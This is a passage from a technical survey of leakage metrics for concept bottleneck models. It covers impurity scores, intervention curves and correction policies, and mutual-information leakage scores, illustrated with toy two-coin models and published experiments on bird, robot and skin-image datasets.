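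The same mixture affects the original comparison between methods. CBMs had the lowest oracle scores in that study. *Concept whitening*, which uses concept labels to align a layer's units with the concepts, scored as badly as or worse than methods without concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that supervision alone doesn't guarantee pure concepts. However, they attribute the high scores of two of the methods without concept labels to representations that don't match individual concepts well. That is a different defect from capturing a concept but also carrying extra information.

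### Leakage about the task label

Neither score uses the task label, so they can detect leakage about the task only when it also improves the prediction of an annotated concept. This happens in the leaky two-coin model because the extra information that helps predict c1 OR c2 is information about c2. The experiment with coloured backgrounds worked for a similar reason. Its classes depended only on the concepts, so a value that encoded the class also encoded something about several concepts.

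This connection can fail when the concept set is incomplete. Suppose the label depends on an unannotated third fair coin, c3, and the encoder outputs 0.05 + 0.8·c1 + 0.1·c3 for concept 1 and the true value for concept 2. Then c3 can be recovered exactly from the value for concept 1. That value still predicts c1 perfectly and c2 no better than chance, so the oracle score is 0 and the niche score is 0.5, the same as for the clean model. Parisini and colleagues make this objection to the oracle score, and in their experiments, leakage about the task was usually the more important kind.

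Debole and colleagues measure the two kinds of leakage separately. For leakage about the task, they sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true values of the first ℓ concepts and one from the learned values. They average the amounts by which the learned values do better and scale the result so that its maximum is 1. If the learned values of weakly related concepts predict the label better than the true values can, they must contain extra information about the label.

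In the leaky two-coin model, a single learned value is enough to determine the label, so this measure reaches its maximum of 1, while the clean model scores 0. It would also detect the leak from the unannotated coin if a linear classifier can use it. The measure finds only what a linear classifier can read, a weakness similar to that of the impurity scores.

### How later work has used the scores

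Furby and colleagues used the oracle score in their playing-card study and published both the oracle and purity matrices. The oracle matrices show which cards predict one another because of how the hands were dealt, and the purity matrices show which extra connections the encoder learned. The matrices are more informative than the scores, which differed too little between fixed and varied hands to show on their own whether a model had a serious problem.

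*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) uses impurity to validate new metrics, which test whether related concepts, such as a yellow head and a yellow neck, have similar representations. The metrics compare each concept's nearest neighbours between training runs, between clean and noisy data, and against the concepts' effects on the label. Better results on these metrics correlated with lower leakage, which Raman and colleagues offer as support for the metrics. That support depends on the quality of the leakage measure. If part of a high oracle score comes from poorly learned concepts, the correlation may show only that badly trained models do badly on both. The impurity scores also do not detect the locality faults that Raman and colleagues measured.

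Debole and colleagues applied the oracle score to CBMs that learn their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators. They reported it alongside concept AUC, their task-leakage measure and DCI. On three datasets, models with high concept accuracy did not reliably do well on the other measures, so a developer who checks only accuracy could choose the wrong model. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage with mutual-information scores instead of impurity scores.

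*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive recent use of both scores. It adds a training term that limits how much information the concept values share with the input, and reports lower impurity for every type of CBM tested. For jointly trained soft CBMs on CUB, the term lowered the oracle score from 4.69% to about 2.0% and the niche score from 66.25% to 62.3%. Removing the half of the concepts most informative about the species raised the two scores to 16.29% and 78.39% without the term, and to about 13.2% and 72.8% with it.

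These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The first pair for the ordinary model, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, is identical to the pair Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported in 2023 for their hand-made pure representation. For two other types of model, the results without the added term are the same on CUB as on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. Every average for a third dataset, aPY, is within 0.1 percentage points of the AwA2 average. Results from different datasets would not normally agree so closely, and Galliamov and colleagues don't explain why these do.

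Even if the figures are right, the niche scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Because the true concepts of CUB are strongly correlated, the true labels alone would score above 50%, so a drop from 66% to 62% could be a large or a small part of the avoidable impurity.

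## Intervention gains

The impurity scores use probes, so they measure only what a concept layer contains. Interventions test how the label predictor uses that content. If the value for "black wings" represents black wings, replacing a wrong value with the true one should usually improve the model's answer. The *intervention gain* is the change in task accuracy after such corrections.

### The procedure

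Researchers usually simulate a user who knows the true concepts, taking the values from the labels of the test data:

1. Choose which concepts to correct for each input.
2. Replace their values in the concept layer and leave the other values as the encoder predicted them.
3. Run the label predictor again on the changed layer.
4. Repeat with more concepts and plot task accuracy against the number corrected. This plot is the *intervention curve*.

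For example, suppose a model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1, and the user can see that the wings are black. The replacement in step 2 is then:

| The label predictor receives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Binary values | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.1 | 1 |
| Logits | −2.2 | 95th percentile of this concept's training logits |
| CEM vectors | 0.1 · v⁺ + 0.9 · v⁻ | v⁺ |

The percentile rule for logits is a workaround that may reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped their joint CUB model more when it passed on probabilities instead of logits, and they suspected that the percentile rule was part of the reason.

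CEMs have a different problem, because a label predictor trained only on mixtures of v⁺ and v⁻ may respond weakly to one of them alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore train CEMs with *RandInt*, which randomly replaces predicted probabilities with the true values. A CEM's gain partly reflects this training on the same operation used to test it.

### Which concepts to correct first

The order of correction can change the curve a great deal. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used one fixed order, computed on validation data. Correcting only two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade from 0 to 3. On CUB, they corrected related concepts together, since a person who looks up the wing colour can settle all the wing-colour concepts at once. They chose the groups at random, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected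 several groups, probably because many corrections were irrelevant to the bird.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared *policies*, which are rules for choosing the order in which to correct concepts. Each policy scores every concept and corrects the highest-scoring one first. Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, c is its true value, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

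| Policy | Score of a concept |
|---|---|
| Random | a random number |
| Uncertainty | 1 / \|p − 0.5\| |
| Contribution | sum over classes of \|p · (slope of the class score with respect to p)\| |
| Expected change | (1 − p) · D(answer with the concept at 0, current answer) + p · D(answer with the concept at 1, current answer) |
| Concept loss | \|p − c\| |

On CUB, random correction needed 43 concepts to halve the task error, while the uncertainty policy needed 12. The difference was smaller with grouped concepts, where random correction needed 11 of the 28 groups and the uncertainty policy needed 7. Expected change did best on SkinCon, a set of skin photographs, but its lead over random correction was modest. It also takes more computation because it runs the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, although an expert's time would normally cost far more. The concept-loss policy did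 very well on every dataset, but nobody could use it in practice because it needs the true values to choose which ones to ask for.

A steep curve can therefore come from a good policy rather than a good concept layer, and curves from different papers are comparable only if the policies match.

### Scores for the curve

Let A(n) be the task accuracy after n corrections, out of N possible ones. Galliamov and colleagues count corrections in groups and use two summaries of the curve:

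area under the intervention curve = [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(N)] / N

average gain per correction = [A(N) − A(0)] / N

The average gain depends only on the two ends of the curve, so it doesn't show a drop in between. For an ordinary soft joint CBM on CUB, the reported starting accuracy is 70.8%, the area under the curve is 54.4% and the average gain is slightly positive. The curve must therefore have dropped well below its starting point and then recovered.

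*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a 2025 paper on interventions under distribution shift, computes the area separately for ordinary inputs and for inputs unlike the training data. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the change in loss instead of accuracy:

intervenability = average of [loss before the intervention − loss after it]

The average runs over the inputs and over the edits that a chosen policy would make. Unlike accuracy, the loss also changes when a correction makes the model more or less confident in the same answer.

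Parisini and colleagues define an *intervention score* that doesn't depend on the order of correction:

intervention score = R − A(N)

R is the accuracy of a label predictor with the same design as the model's, trained and tested on the true concepts. A(N) is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor on the true concepts. A score of zero means that the model's label predictor is as accurate on true concepts as one trained on them, and higher scores are worse. Each row of the next table compares two models with nearly the same accuracies.

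| Dataset | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | soft, λ = 5; logit, λ = 5 | 99.3%; 99.5% | 99.0%; 99.1% | 0; 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | logit, λ = 5; logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.3%; 99.2% | 96.5%; 96.5% | 0; 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | soft, λ = 0.1; soft, λ = 0.01 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 0; 0.674 |

The last model is perfect on both standard measures but loses about two thirds of its accuracy when given the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues chose these pairs because their curves differed, so the table is evidence that such models exist but not that they are common.

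The two-coin models show the same pattern. The leaky model outputs 1 when the value for concept 1 exceeds 0.10. After a user replaces that value with the true c1, the model outputs c1, which is wrong when c1 is 0 and c2 is 1.

| Concepts corrected | Leaky model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Concept 1 | 75% | 100% |
| Concept 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 75% | 100% |

A label predictor trained on the true coins can compute their OR perfectly, so the leaky model's intervention score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the clean model's is 0. The area under the leaky model's curve is 75% if concept 1 is corrected first, 87.5% if concept 2 is corrected first, and 81.25% on average. Correcting only concept 2 changes nothing, because the label predictor doesn't use it.

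No other replacement value would make the leaky model correct in every case. Setting "absent" to 0.10 or less gives the wrong answer when only c2 is 1, and setting it higher gives the wrong answer when both coins are 0.

### The robots benchmark

Real datasets make it hard to tell why corrections fail, because the labels may be wrong or an important concept may be missing. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this by using pictures of fictional robots. Each robot is labelled a "Glorp" or a "Drent" by a known rule based on its body parts. Features such as a round head, antennae and a closed mouth count equally towards "Glorp", pointy feet count somewhat more, and knees and elbows count against it. The labels include a little randomness, so even a model given every feature can reach only 99% accuracy. At 32 by 32 pixels, the encoder recognises knees no better than chance.

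The feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training images contain only six of them. The test images contain all ten equally often. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on five sets of concepts. The first had the seven concepts of the true rule, apart from elbows. The second had the concepts that annotators would list after seeing the training images, with six specific foot shapes in place of "pointy feet". The third had the same concepts as the second, but the image-text model CLIP labelled them. A language model wrote the fourth set, and the fifth consisted of single words that CLIP ranked.

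The policy uses the model's concept probabilities to estimate how likely a correction is to change the answer, and corrects a robot only if this chance exceeds 20%, so "All concepts" means every concept of the selected robots. The table gives the average accuracy of a CBM over ten training runs when the corrections are always right. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Concept set | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
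|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' concepts | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| CLIP's single words | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

With the right concepts, correcting just one concept per robot was enough for the concept bottleneck model (CBM) to outperform the ordinary network, but with machine-labelled concepts, the CBM did little better than chance even after every concept was corrected.

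The same policy would make the leaky two-coin model less accurate. When only c2 is 1, the value for concept 1 is 0.15, so the policy estimates an 85% chance that a user will set it to 0 and change the answer. In the other three rows the chance is at most 15%. The policy would therefore intervene only in the row where the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. A search for influential corrections also finds the cases where a model depends most on leaked information.

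Correction cannot add information that the annotators' concepts leave out. For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot shape, all six foot concepts are correctly "absent", so the layer cannot record whether the feet are pointy. After full correction, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. With the concepts of the true rule, the figures were 91% and 93%.

The CEM's vectors contained the missing foot shape, so they could in principle pass it on to the label predictor. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet identified the shape from the vectors with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on familiar feet reached only 30–90% on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The label predictor was also trained only on familiar feet, so it made little use of the information, and the corrected CEM did not outperform the ordinary network.

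### Giving a model its own answers

A correction supplies the true concept value and erases any other information the old value contained. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions on the same robots and concepts but supplied the model's own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent". This never switches a concept between present and absent, so any change in accuracy comes from the replacement itself.

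The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots the policy selected, averaged over the three correction budgets. The last column subtracts the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of using the true values, which isolates the gain from having correct values.

| Concept set | Model | Own answers | True values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | +25.4 |
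| True rule | CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | +34.4 |
| Labelled by CLIP | CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| Labelled by CLIP | CEM | −3.6 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| Written by a language model | CBM | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |

For the CBM with machine-labelled concepts, replacement alone caused most of the loss. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that such models rely on leakage, which any intervention destroys. The CBM trained on the true rule loses nothing when its own answers are substituted, because its label predictor already works with binary values.

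For the CEM trained on the true rule, the control shows that replacement itself lowers accuracy by 16.4 points. The true values more than make up for this loss, raising accuracy 18 points above its original level, so an ordinary intervention curve would look good.

However, the control can't separate leakage from legitimate uncertainty. If a wing is blurred, an encoder might give "black" a probability of 0.55, and a label predictor can reasonably give that value less weight than 0.99. Rounding turns both into "present". Some of the loss in the control may therefore come from discarding this uncertainty, particularly when detectors are poor.

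Corrections did similar damage on real data. On Derm7pt, a skin-image dataset with seven concepts, a CBM trained on clinicians' labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8% after full correction. A CBM trained on CLIP's labels fell from 69.7% to 62.4% after one correction and recovered to 68.8% only after all seven concepts were corrected. On 25 bird species from CUB, full correction raised the model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the one with CLIP's labels from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this result comes from a single training run.

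### Errors by the person or system that corrects

Because real users make mistakes, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. They compared it with a language model that looked at a larger version of each picture and was also right about 80% of the time on average. The CBM recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections with the expert's answers, but only 11% with the language model's.

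The difference came from one concept, knees. The language model did no better than chance on it, the encoder couldn't detect it either, and it needed correcting most often. Swapping only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees also swapped their results. With the concepts of the true rule and one correction per robot, the expert's result fell from 88.6% to 84.0%, and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. An intervener's average accuracy is thus a poor guide to its usefulness if its errors fall on the concepts that the encoder also gets wrong.

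More corrections can make results worse when the intervener makes mistakes. The expert's score fell from 88.6% after one correction to 86.0% after all of them, presumably because the expert began to overwrite values the encoder had got right.

Correcting a concept affects the predicted label only if the label predictor uses that concept. In another test, the researchers constrained the label predictor so that knees could not count against "Glorp", which set the weight on knees to zero. This made the CBM *more* accurate before any correction, because it no longer relied on a useless detector. But full correction then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.

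### When the curve falls

Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage in CBMs, but that leakage can also be present when performance is good. Several results fit the first claim. Koh and colleagues found that an x-ray model trained with little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when its concept predictions were corrected. Almudévar and colleagues also saw the error of CBMs rise after several corrections, which they attribute to extra information in the representations. On AwA2, where all their models retained little of this information, the responses to corrections were almost identical.

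"Always" is too strong, because a label predictor can also depend on the *scale* of the concept values. Suppose an encoder outputs 0.45 for every absent coin and 0.95 for every present one, and the label predictor outputs 1 when the two values add up to more than 1.1. Each value depends only on its own coin, so nothing leaks, and all the predicted labels are right. But if exactly one coin is present, replacing the encoder's values with the true ones gives a sum of 1, and the model wrongly outputs 0. The table compares this model with others built from the same simple parts.

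| Encoder | Answers 1 when | Accuracy before | After full correction | Intervention score | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | value 1 > 0.10 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.707 |
| Clean | sum > 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky | sum > 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.707 |
| 0.45 or 0.95 | sum > 1.1 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | sum > 0.5 | 75% | 100% | 0 | 0.707 |

The oddly scaled model has the worst intervention score even though it has no leakage. Percentile replacement would distinguish the two faults here. It would insert 0.45 and 0.95, which would keep the oddly scaled model at 100%, while the leaky model would still fall to 75%.

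A curve can also fall because the "corrections" are wrong. Shin and colleagues tested this on CUB images for which the encoder had already predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. The procedure had set a body part's concepts to 0 whenever that part was out of view, even though a black tern still has black wings when they are hidden. Koh and colleagues had avoided this by correcting only the concepts for visible parts.

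Partial corrections can create combinations of values that the label predictor has never seen. *TRACE* (2026), a CBM that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, has related concepts for a tumour's measurements, their percentage change and whether the change passes a threshold. Correcting one without the others can leave them inconsistent. When concepts were corrected at random, performance fell below its starting level after more than two corrections. When the most influential concepts were corrected first, performance rose sharply over about the first five corrections and then levelled off. Performance can drop partway through a series of corrections and recover by the end, so Verghese and colleagues also record the worst intermediate step.

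The concept set and the label predictor limit how high the curve can go. In synthetic data from Shin and colleagues, full correction removed all errors when every relevant concept was in the layer, but left an error of about 13% when half were hidden. On SkinCon, an error of about 29% remained, and corrections raised the error of sequential and joint models under every policy. A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. When Parisini and colleagues trained linear label predictors on true concepts for three nonlinear tasks, accuracy was 69%, 81% and 86%. This may also explain why models with a linear label predictor in the x-ray study gained less from corrections than models with a small network, despite similar starting accuracy.

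The intervention score accounts for these limits by comparing the model with R rather than perfect accuracy, but this can hide leakage. Suppose a joint model reaches 99% accuracy by leaking information that its concepts lack, then falls to 79% when the concepts are corrected. If R is also 79%, the score is zero. Only the gain shows the 20-point fall, so researchers should report both the score and the gain.

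### When the curve rises

Three models in the last table end at 100%, but only one of them is clean. A leaky encoder does no harm under intervention if the label predictor doesn't rely on the leak, so the curve measures what the label predictor uses rather than what the representation contains. The encoder that always outputs 0.5 has the largest gain, 25 points, because its outputs need the most correction, so a large gain can be a sign of poor detectors.

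A steep rise on CUB is partly due to images of the same species sharing concept labels, because supplying all the labels nearly amounts to supplying the species. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept brought the error on CUB to zero. They also looked at black terns, most of which have black underparts in the dataset, though some have white ones. For the birds with white underparts, an intervention reduced the error only if it wrongly changed the value to black.

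In CEMs, leakage can even make the curve steeper. RandInt trains the vector that matches the true concept value to help predict the task label, so that vector may come to contain more information about the label than the other vector. An intervention then selects the more informative vector, and accuracy rises for a reason unrelated to the concept's meaning. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage*. They found it in CEMs trained on CUB and on a synthetic tabular dataset, but not on three other datasets.

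Setting concepts to deliberately wrong values is a further check on whether a model uses them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should react weakly to wrong values as well as right ones. On CUB, a CEM gained less from true values than the paper's own model did, and lost less when every value was wrong. In the two-coin example, correcting concept 2 doesn't distinguish the leaky model from the clean one, because both stay at 100%. Setting concept 2 to the wrong value leaves the leaky model at 100% but lowers the clean model to 50%, which shows that only the clean model uses the concept.

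*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether a gain depends on which concepts change. Mild interventions raised accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%, fixing 61% of the errors but changing 10% of the answers that had been right. As a control, the researchers shuffled the match between concept labels and units, keeping the number of concepts present in each image and the overall frequency of each concept the same. They conclude that the gain depends on this match. The control does not show how much of the gain on CUB comes from labels that identify the species.

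## Mutual-information leakage scores and how they compare with the impurity scores

Interventions reveal a leak only if the label predictor relies on it, and the impurity scores reveal one only if it helps predict an annotated concept. Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores without these restrictions, which compare the mutual information in the learned concept values with that in the true ones. The *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) measures extra information about the task label, and the *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) measures extra information that the concept values share with one another.

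### The two scores

Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the learned value, and H for entropy, the uncertainty of a variable. The CTL of one concept is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

and a model's CTL is the average over its concepts. Dividing by H(y) turns the excess into a share of the label's total uncertainty. For a pair of concepts,

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) · H(cⱼ)))

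and a model's ICL is the average over all pairs. Both scores subtract what the true concepts reveal, so a natural correlation between grey wings and grey tails doesn't count as leakage.

In the two-coin example, y is 0 in one row out of four, so H(y) is 0.811 bits. The true c1 settles the label when it is 1 and leaves one bit of uncertainty when it is 0. On average 0.5 bits remain, so I(c1; y) is 0.311. The leaky model's value for concept 1 settles the label in every row, which gives

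CTL₁ = (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.616

Concept 2 has the same score, so the model's CTL is 0.616. Each learned value has four equally likely outcomes, so its entropy is 2 bits. Either value determines the other, so they share 2 bits. The true coins share none, so the ICL is 2/√(2 · 2) − 0 = 1. The clean model scores 0 on both CTL and ICL.

This calculation treats the values as discrete, but a trained network outputs continuous values. Parisini and colleagues therefore use a nearest-neighbour estimator, known as KSG after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Imagine plotting two variables A and B against each other for N inputs. Around each point, the method draws a square just large enough to reach the third-nearest neighbour. It then counts how many points lie within the same distance on A alone (n_A) and on B alone (n_B). If A and B were unrelated, about n_A · n_B / N points would fall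 inside the square. The estimate, in nats, is roughly

average over points of ln(3N / (n_A · n_B))

With 1,000 inputs and three points in the square, counts of 55 and 55 give an estimate of about 0. With counts of 10 and 10, only 0.1 points would be expected in the square by chance, so the estimate is ln(3/0.1) = ln(30), or 3.4 nats.

The method trains no probe, and its squares shrink where the data are dense. It should therefore detect finer structure than the fixed-width histogram that missed the hidden information in the original impurity experiments. The bands in those experiments held about 90 samples each on average, so a point's three nearest neighbours would mostly lie in its own band.

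The normalisation is less reliable for ICL than for CTL. Parisini and colleagues say that dividing by the entropies keeps ICL between 0 and 1, which is true for discrete values. But the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and can be negative. For a value spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, for example, it is −1 bit. ICL scores for soft and logit models may therefore depend on how the software handles entropy. CTL avoids this problem because it divides by the entropy of a discrete label, but its scale depends on the task. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.6 bits, so a concept that leaks one bit about the species has a CTL of only 0.13.

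The model-level scores are averages, so they can hide a problem in one concept. Parisini and colleagues also publish the scores for each concept, which could help a user identify risky corrections. In one of their comparisons, one concept leaked about equally in both models, although leakage in the other concepts differed greatly between the two.

### Leaks that the scores miss

CTL looks at one concept at a time and ICL at two, so neither can detect information about the label that only a combination of concepts reveals. Suppose the label is a fair coin u that nobody annotated, and the encoder also detects an irrelevant fair coin r. It outputs

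concept 1: 0.05 + 0.8·c1 + 0.1·r

concept 2: 0.05 + 0.8·c2 + 0.1·(1 if exactly one of r and u is 1, otherwise 0)

Neither value alone gives any information about u, and the two are independent, so CTL and ICL are both 0. The oracle impurity score is also 0, and the niche score is 0.5, its "no impurity" value. Yet a label predictor that combines the two values can recover u every time, while the true concepts would allow only 50% accuracy. The task-leakage score of Debole and colleagues is computed from several concepts together, but its linear classifiers can't compute the "exactly one" function.

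The cut-off at zero also gives an uninformative encoder the same CTL as a perfect model. An encoder that always outputs 0.5 carries no information about the label, so the difference inside the brackets is −0.384 and the CTL becomes 0. Parisini and colleagues intend this, since they regard a negative difference as a sign of poor concept learning rather than leakage. But a value can also lose information about its own concept and gain the same amount from elsewhere. If an encoder swaps the two coins, so that "concept 1" reports c2 and "concept 2" reports c1, each value carries exactly as much information about the label as the correct concept would. CTL and ICL are then both 0, although each value represents the wrong concept.

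The table adds the new scores for the two-coin models from the intervention tests. Each model outputs 1 when the sum of the values exceeds 0.5, unless the first column gives another rule.

| Encoder | Concept accuracy | Oracle impurity | CTL | ICL | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky (answers 1 when value 1 > 0.10) | 100% | 0.707 | 0.616 | 1 | 0.25 |
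| Leaky | 100% | 0.707 | 0.616 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 or 0.95 (answers 1 when sum > 1.1) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The ICL of the constant encoder is strictly 0/0, counted here as 0.) The new scores separate leakage from poor concept learning, whereas the oracle score mixes the two. But they don't measure whether a value represents its own concept, so they need to be reported alongside concept accuracy.

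### Measuring all the concepts together

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat the whole concept layer as one variable. Their measure is the information that all the learned values add about the label for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate it with two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true concepts, and the second from both the true and learned values. After calibrating both, they compute each classifier's average negative log-probability of the correct label and subtract the second average from the first. In the example with the hidden coin u, the measure equals one bit, which is all of the leaked information.

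This measure does not detect the leak in the original two-coin model. The true coins already determine y, so both terms are 0 whatever the encoder does. The same happens on CUB with its usual species-level concept labels, because each species has its own pattern of concepts. The original annotations of individual photographs agree with those labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the true per-photograph concepts identified just 37.5% of the birds, so much information about the species could still leak. Whether a CUB model leaks by this measure therefore depends heavily on which concept labels are treated as true.

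Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial concept values with a controlled amount of extra information added. They used 30 levels of leakage, with 500 to 10,000 samples and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell as the leakage fell, but they depended on the classifier. Gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. In noisy data, their estimates barely changed with the level of leakage. In a preliminary test on trained soft CBMs, the measure fell as λ rose, as expected.

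### How to test a metric

Choosing between these scores requires a standard for judging metrics. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) borrowed one from the theory of psychological testing, where a test is judged by its reliability (whether it gives stable results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). They applied this standard to measures of concepts found inside language models.

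For reliability, they computed each measure twice on the same concepts and required a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two runs. They also split the text into J = 10 batches and computed Cronbach's alpha,

α = J/(J − 1) · [1 − (sum of the variances on each batch) / (variance of the total)]

which is close to 1 when the concepts that score high on one batch also score high on the others. This second check is the more demanding one for a deterministic measure, which gives the same answer twice as long as the data stay the same. Four measures failed. One, which asked a language model to describe a concept and then predict when it would be active, gave different results when repeated. The other three varied too much between batches.

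To test validity, Li and colleagues compared automatic measures of readability with human ratings of how readable a concept's inputs were. The best measure had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.56 with the ratings. They also checked that measures of the same property agreed with each other more than with measures of other properties. Measures of faithfulness, here meaning how much perturbing a concept changes the output, had correlations of about 0.5 with one another and at most 0.3 with readability.

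A leakage score should pass four tests. It should be repeatable and agree with an independent criterion. The other two tests use models built so that their leakage is known. A model without leakage should score zero, and a model with a known leak should score clearly higher. Kumar and Ahuja's test with random concepts is a check of this last kind for completeness scores.

### Repeatability and cases that should score zero

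Parisini and colleagues evaluated each score five times on every model. The oracle impurity score varied widely, which they attributed to randomness in training its probes. Its intervals were usually too wide to show a significant difference even between two models with very different leakage. CTL and ICL varied much less. Averaging many runs would make the oracle score more stable, but would require a lot of computation for a large concept set.

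Hard CBMs whose encoders were trained without the task loss should score zero. For these models, CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset, whether the true concepts were strongly or weakly related. The oracle score was always above zero and about as high as for models with substantial leakage. The niche score was also high for hard models.

This failure occurs partly because the oracle score counts poorly learned concepts as impurity, and a hard CBM with imperfect detectors has some poorly learned concepts. But users can't distinguish poor learning from leakage by the score alone, so the objection still applies when they use it to measure leakage.

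The test is also easier for CTL to pass than it looks. A hard CBM's mistakes can carry information, although Parisini and colleagues say that such a model cannot leak by construction. If a hard encoder marks concept 1 as present whenever either coin is 1, it is wrong in one row out of four, and its value equals the task label. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Mahinpei and colleagues that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. A hard CBM that scores zero may have no leakage, or it may leak less information than its detectors lose.

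On CUB, a hard model would get a CTL near zero almost automatically, even if it recognised the species and looked up the wing colour. The species determines every species-level label, so I(cᵢ; y) equals the concept's full entropy. If a hard detector outputs "present" about as often as the label does, its mutual information with the species cannot exceed that entropy. Saralajew and colleagues make the same point about the whole layer, noting that under species-level labels a vector of hard concepts can still identify the species.

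### Cases that should score badly

Pairs of models with equal accuracies are the hardest test, because the usual scores can't tell them apart. Parisini and colleagues computed the leakage scores for the three equal-accuracy pairs from the intervention tests, in which one model had an intervention score of 0 and the other a score of 0.301, 0.139 or 0.674. CTL and ICL together identified the worse model in all three pairs, which the oracle score could not do with statistical confidence.

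Parisini and colleagues combine the two scores by saying that a model leaks more than another if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, the comparison is inconclusive. They applied this rule to models trained under conditions that should encourage leakage. Removing concepts from the training set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but it levelled off above zero, and in one set of soft models it rose again when λ became very large.

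In the equal-accuracy pairs, the niche impurity score tended to be *lower* for the model with more leakage, when it should have been higher. Parisini and colleagues don't explain why, but how the score is calculated suggests a reason. It excludes every representation that correlates with a concept above a threshold, then tests what the rest can predict. A strong leak raises the correlation, so the score excludes the leaking representation at more thresholds.

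The two-coin model shows that the niche score can fall when leakage rises. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.05 + 0.5·c1 + 0.4·c2 for concept 1, and the same formula with the coins swapped for concept 2. Concept accuracy is still 100%, but the other coin now moves each value by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The correlation between a value and the other coin rises from 0.12 to 0.62, while the niche score falls from 0.94 to 0.69. A drop in the niche score, like those Galliamov and colleagues report, is therefore poor evidence of less leakage unless other scores support the same conclusion.

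There is also a known-bad case for CTL and ICL. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs trained on the robot pictures with the annotators' concepts, in a single training run.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (a probabilistic variant) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (an energy-based variant) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

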